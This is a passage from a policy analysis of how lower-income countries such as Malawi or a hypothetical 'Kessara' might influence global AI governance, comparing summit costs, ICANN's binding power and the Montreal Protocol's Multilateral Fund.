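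AI is at that early stage now. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) discusses how to decide which countries and companies count as "AI-leading", and recommends published criteria for joining one track of the summits. Possible criteria include technical capability, research infrastructure, experience of AI governance and geographical diversity. Malawi could hope to qualify only on geographical diversity, so it has more to gain from trying to influence the criteria now than from attending the resulting summits.

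### Travel money, preparation and blocs

Subsidies increased participation but rarely changed outcomes. ICANN's larger discount programme drew many more requests for help but no more African applications, and its travel grants do not cover the drafting done between meetings. Travel funding may still have had effects that nobody has measured.

One subsidy did lead to a result. Aid for the IGF's manual on community networks, which Brazil's regulator cited, paid for several years of work by people who knew the subject. This is a single case from an upper-middle-income country, but it suggests funding work between meetings before funding more travel to them.

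Preparation at home looks more useful than travel, and Kenya is the best evidence. Kenyans began organising during WSIS, and the country later licensed community networks, joined the network of AI safety institutes and took part in the G7's talks on incidents. But Kenya also has one of Africa's larger economies and hosts the UN's African headquarters, and both would attract invitations without that preparation.

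In other countries, preparation did not always determine the outcome. Brazil had some of the best-prepared diplomats in the developing world and still lost control of .amazon. India had plenty of experts during WSIS, but its development ministries stayed away. Bangladesh had no strong national strategy for the summit, yet it changed the text with one precise request. Preparation seems to help when a good argument can settle the matter, as it can with a national regulator, and to help much less when a foreign company or government makes the decision.

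Blocs did best when they had something to withhold. African governments could withhold their signatures at WSIS and their approval of .africa. The eight Amazon countries could delay a company for years through ICANN's advisory committee. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN committee on internet policy, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance the End of Multi-Stakeholderism*. They had no comparable way to press the United States, and the UN never created the committee. In Geneva in 2026, the G77 had no joint text to delay.

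The veto that consensus rules provide helped African governments at WSIS, but it also helps the United States in ICANN's governmental committee. Blocs can only ask for what all their members want, so a G77 member that cares about testing frontier models has to speak for itself or find a smaller group. The .africa case suggests that a regional bloc with one narrow demand is more effective than a country acting alone or the whole G77.

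Hosting meetings was another route to influence, and it gave India and Brazil more than any seat did. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), written before the New Delhi summit, found a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global South in the earlier meetings and described India's turn as host as a hopeful sign. Few lower-income countries could afford to host.

### What two officials would need in 2027

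Suppose that a lower-income government has two officials who follow AI, and that both go to the main meetings open to them in 2027. Four trips would cover these:

- The second Global Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the United Nations.
- The Geneva AI Summit is on 21 and 22 June, according to BAKOM. The ITU's AI for Good meeting runs in the same city from 21 to 25 June, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit*, so one trip covers both.
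- The review of the Global Digital Compact is due in New York in September. Assume that it takes two days.
- No host for the 2027 IGF appears to be public yet. Assume five days, the length of the Nairobi meeting in CADE's *Internet Governance Forum 2026*.

The International Civil Service Commission's *DSA Circular* (2026) gives the daily allowance that UN staff receive for a hotel, meals and small expenses. It is $465 in Switzerland, $590 in New York until August and $670 there from September. For the IGF, the table uses $400, roughly midway between Lusaka ($328) and Brussels ($455). All its figures are for two officials who arrive the day before each meeting and leave the day after. The return fare of $1,500 each is a guess, and readers in Suva or Tunis can substitute their own.

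| Trip | Days in session | Staff days away | Allowances | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, New York | 2 | 8 | $3,540 | $3,000 |
| AI Summit and AI for Good, Geneva | 5 | 14 | $5,580 | $3,000 |
| Compact review, New York | 2 | 8 | $4,020 | $3,000 |
| IGF, host unknown | 5 | 14 | $4,800 | $3,000 |
| Total | 14 | 44 | $17,940 | $12,000 |

*AI for Good Global Summit 2026* lists the cheapest ordinary passes at 50 francs each. Two of them add about $125, bringing the total to roughly $30,000 before visas and insurance. Passes at the next price up, 890 francs, would raise the total by about $2,100, and an extra $500 on each ticket would raise it by $4,000. A ministry that pays its staff less than UN rates would spend less.

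If each official also spends four days per trip reading the drafts, consulting other ministries and reporting back, steps that *Louder Voices* found many delegates skipped, that adds 32 days to the time away. Online consultations and the talks that precede the Dialogue and the review would add another 44 days, if one official spends a day a week on them for 44 weeks. The total, including the time away, is 120 staff days, or 27 per cent of two people's working year if each works 220 days. For Kessara, the invented country whose digital ministry has six staff, it would be 9 per cent of the ministry's staff time.

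Even so, the two officials would miss most of what happened. Nairobi's programme has more than 250 sessions, and two people attending six a day each would see 60 of them. The estimate also leaves out the G20, China's new AI organisation, the safety institutes and every consultation in Brussels. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) counts 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. Most of them will never matter to Kessara, but somebody has to work out which ones do. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a paradox that international frameworks have multiplied while only a few states take part actively and continuously. Given these costs, it is not surprising that so few do.

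A government that had its New York diplomats cover both meetings there would save about $13,600 and 16 days of travel, but it would send no specialists.

Paying the full $30,000 for each of the roughly 75 lower-income economies would cost donors about $2.3 million a year, close to what the IGF's trust fund received in 2025. Travel is therefore cheap to fund. Providing the 120 days of staff time is harder, because donors would have to pay ministry salaries for years and the ministries would have to keep the people they had trained.

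### Why ICANN can bind companies

Each internet name must lead to one place, so everybody has to use the same master list. A company that wants to run an ending such as .com therefore has to accept ICANN's contract, and an engineer from Kampala who changes an ICANN policy changes what companies must do. The shared list also lets ICANN fund itself, because it can charge fees on names that people cannot register anywhere else.

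Charles Mok, a former internet entrepreneur who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, compares the two in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. The founders of internet governance had unique resources to manage, a steady income from them, and an American government that wanted to hand over the work. AI governance has none of these. Mok adds that most people accepted the case for one internet, but nobody sane wants "one world, one AI". Countries see their own AI as a way to protect their autonomy and languages.

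A developer can release a model without being on any central list, so an open working group on frontier AI would have no contract through which to make its conclusions binding. The closest substitute is to set conditions on access to a large market such as the EU's, but Europeans write the rules for that market.

AI has bottlenecks, and different companies and governments own them. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub, while India has at least five and Japan at least four. In June, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models, which showed how far one government's control can reach. Lower-income countries have no seat from which to object, though they had one, at least on paper, when Washington oversaw the internet's master list.

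Mark Datysgeld doubts that anyone could build an ICANN for AI. Commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* in February 2026, he pointed out that people can copy a published model, retrain it and run it on an ordinary graphics card, whatever the authorities decide. He is right about published models, but developers do not publish the ones that governments worry about most. A handful of companies can still decide who has access to those models.

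Shared resources may yet appear in one part of AI. Agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks, need common protocols to connect to that software. Developers gain when everyone uses the same protocol, which creates some pressure towards a single standard, as it did for the internet. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the IETF, which has let any interested person take part since the late 1980s, with the Agentic AI Foundation, the main body for agent protocols, and finds notable differences in how they govern themselves. A programmer in Nairobi might be able to influence an agent standard, but it would cover how an agent logs in to a bank's system, not whether the model behind it was safe to release.

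### Security, a few companies, and speed

Governments increasingly treat frontier models as a security matter, and they do not invite comments on security decisions. Internet governance is closer to this than it was in 2005. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that power over the internet is also moving from open debate to cybersecurity policy, criminal law and alliances, while ICANN and the IGF remain formally intact. If so, the open processes that a country might want to copy from the internet have started to matter less.

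Concentration affects negotiations as well as markets. Camelli and de Mooij warn that smaller states may have to negotiate with firms as well as governments, because the firms' technical lead gives them political influence. Chris McElroy, in the article Datysgeld commented on, contrasts the mostly academic and technical people who built the internet with today's corporate AI developers. Datysgeld thought this view too American, since universities and Chinese laboratories publish much of the research. He suggested the narrower question of who controls the training, release and evaluation of the strongest models. On that question, the UN's Scientific Panel supports McElroy.

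AI also changes faster than these institutions can write rules. ICANN's group on new domain endings took five years. Governments have scheduled the next WSIS review for 2035, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. Anthropic has released at least three versions of Mythos since April 2026. A detailed testing standard that took five years to negotiate would describe models that hardly anyone still used. This pace is hardest on small ministries, because their officials have to relearn much of the subject each year. A duty to warn affected countries within 72 hours would stay useful longer, since it does not depend on how a model works.

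### Whether the internet is still a useful model

Some writers think ICANN shows how to govern AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) calls it a successful case of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority share the work. The paper matches ICANN's features to principles from Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities look after shared resources such as fisheries. The principles include clear membership, rules that the affected people help to make, monitoring, and penalties that rise in steps.

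On paper, ICANN resembles the communities Ostrom studied. It has defined constituencies, regular reviews and a community that can remove directors. But a fishing village can count the people who depend on its fishery, and most of them know one another, whereas billions of people depend on domain names. The people who help make ICANN's rules are mostly those whose employers pay for their time. Ostrom's communities could also withhold a resource from members who cheated. ICANN's master list gives it a similar power, but an AI body would have no such resource.

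At the Internet Governance Forum session *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Luca Belli, a Brazil-based law professor, made the more modest claim that twenty years of discussion about the internet should yield some lessons for AI. McElroy also finds the comparison useful, but as a warning. He believes companies took over ICANN while its public consultations went on, and he expects governments and large developers to do the same with AI.

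Mok concludes that ICANN cannot be a model for AI, but he would keep its bottom-up decision-making. He says ICANN included civil society from the start and AI governance has not. Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, thought he was recommending ICANN and replied on CircleID, citing companies that won reviews and got nothing. He answered that she had misread him. They agree that ICANN's narrow technical mandate does not suit AI, but disagree about how valuable its openness was. Bekele wants a new institution whose hearings can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and she wants the Global South to help write its rules.

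The case for including lower-income countries does not depend on the internet analogy. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument may be effectiveness, because dangerous actors can move to wherever the rules are weakest, as terrorists and cybercriminals do. This argument is weaker for the training of frontier models, which a few companies do in a few countries. The United States and China could regulate nearly all of it between them. The argument is much stronger once a dangerous model is available to download, because criminals can then run it from almost any country, and every country's defence depends partly on police and network engineers elsewhere.

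### The ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol guarantees developing countries half the seats on a body that spends substantial sums, which they have not had in any of the eight cases. The protocol, agreed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the fund pays developing countries to comply. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and governments choose them every year.

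The voting rule matters more than the seats. UNEP's *Executive Committee* explains that a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so that neither donors nor recipients dominate. If all fourteen members vote, a decision needs at least ten votes, including four from each side. Even if all seven donors agree, they still need four recipients. Neither side can release the money without the other, whereas at the UN the G77 can outvote everyone else but rich countries can ignore the resolution.

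The Multilateral Fund pays for closing factories that make the chemicals, converting others, and training technicians and customs officers. It also pays for national ozone offices, which provide domestic staffing that travel grants do not. The fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2025 it approved 286 projects worth $138 million. *Financing for Climate* (2024), a paper from the G-24, a group of developing countries that works on international finance, reports that the protocol covered nearly all of these countries' net compliance costs.

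UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists seven members for the developing side: Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico. Only Cameroon, India and Lesotho are lower-income countries, and Kuwait is rich. Still, Lesotho has a vote on how to spend the money, and it held the vice-chair in 2025.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to three conditions: scientific agreement about the danger, substitutes for the harmful product, and payments that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. AI meets these conditions poorly. Scientists do not agree on how dangerous frontier models are, and developers hold much of the evidence. No substitute has the same abilities without the risks. AI development also moves faster and is more competitive.

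AI is also hard to measure. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* lists measuring outcomes among the lessons of the ozone treaty. A customs officer can weigh a cylinder of refrigerant, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet agree on how to measure what a model can do.

The biggest difference is what donors got for their money. Rich countries needed developing ones to join the ozone treaty, because growing numbers of refrigerators in China and India could have cancelled out their own cuts. Most lower-income countries train no frontier models, so they have nothing to stop doing, and a donor gains little from paying them to comply. India is the main exception. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund to supply models, computing power and training (*UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*). That would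 be aid, which donors can cut when budgets tighten, whereas the ozone fund was closer to payment for cooperation the donors needed.

Donors might similarly pay for defence against AI attacks. Attackers can use a weak network in one country to attack others, so rich governments have their own reasons to want a competent response team in every country. The ozone fund's approvals for 2025, divided among 75 lower-income economies, would come to about $1.8 million each, which could pay for a small team. Equal votes would matter in such a fund, because donors would care most about attacks that could reach them, while Kessara would want its own banks' software repaired first.
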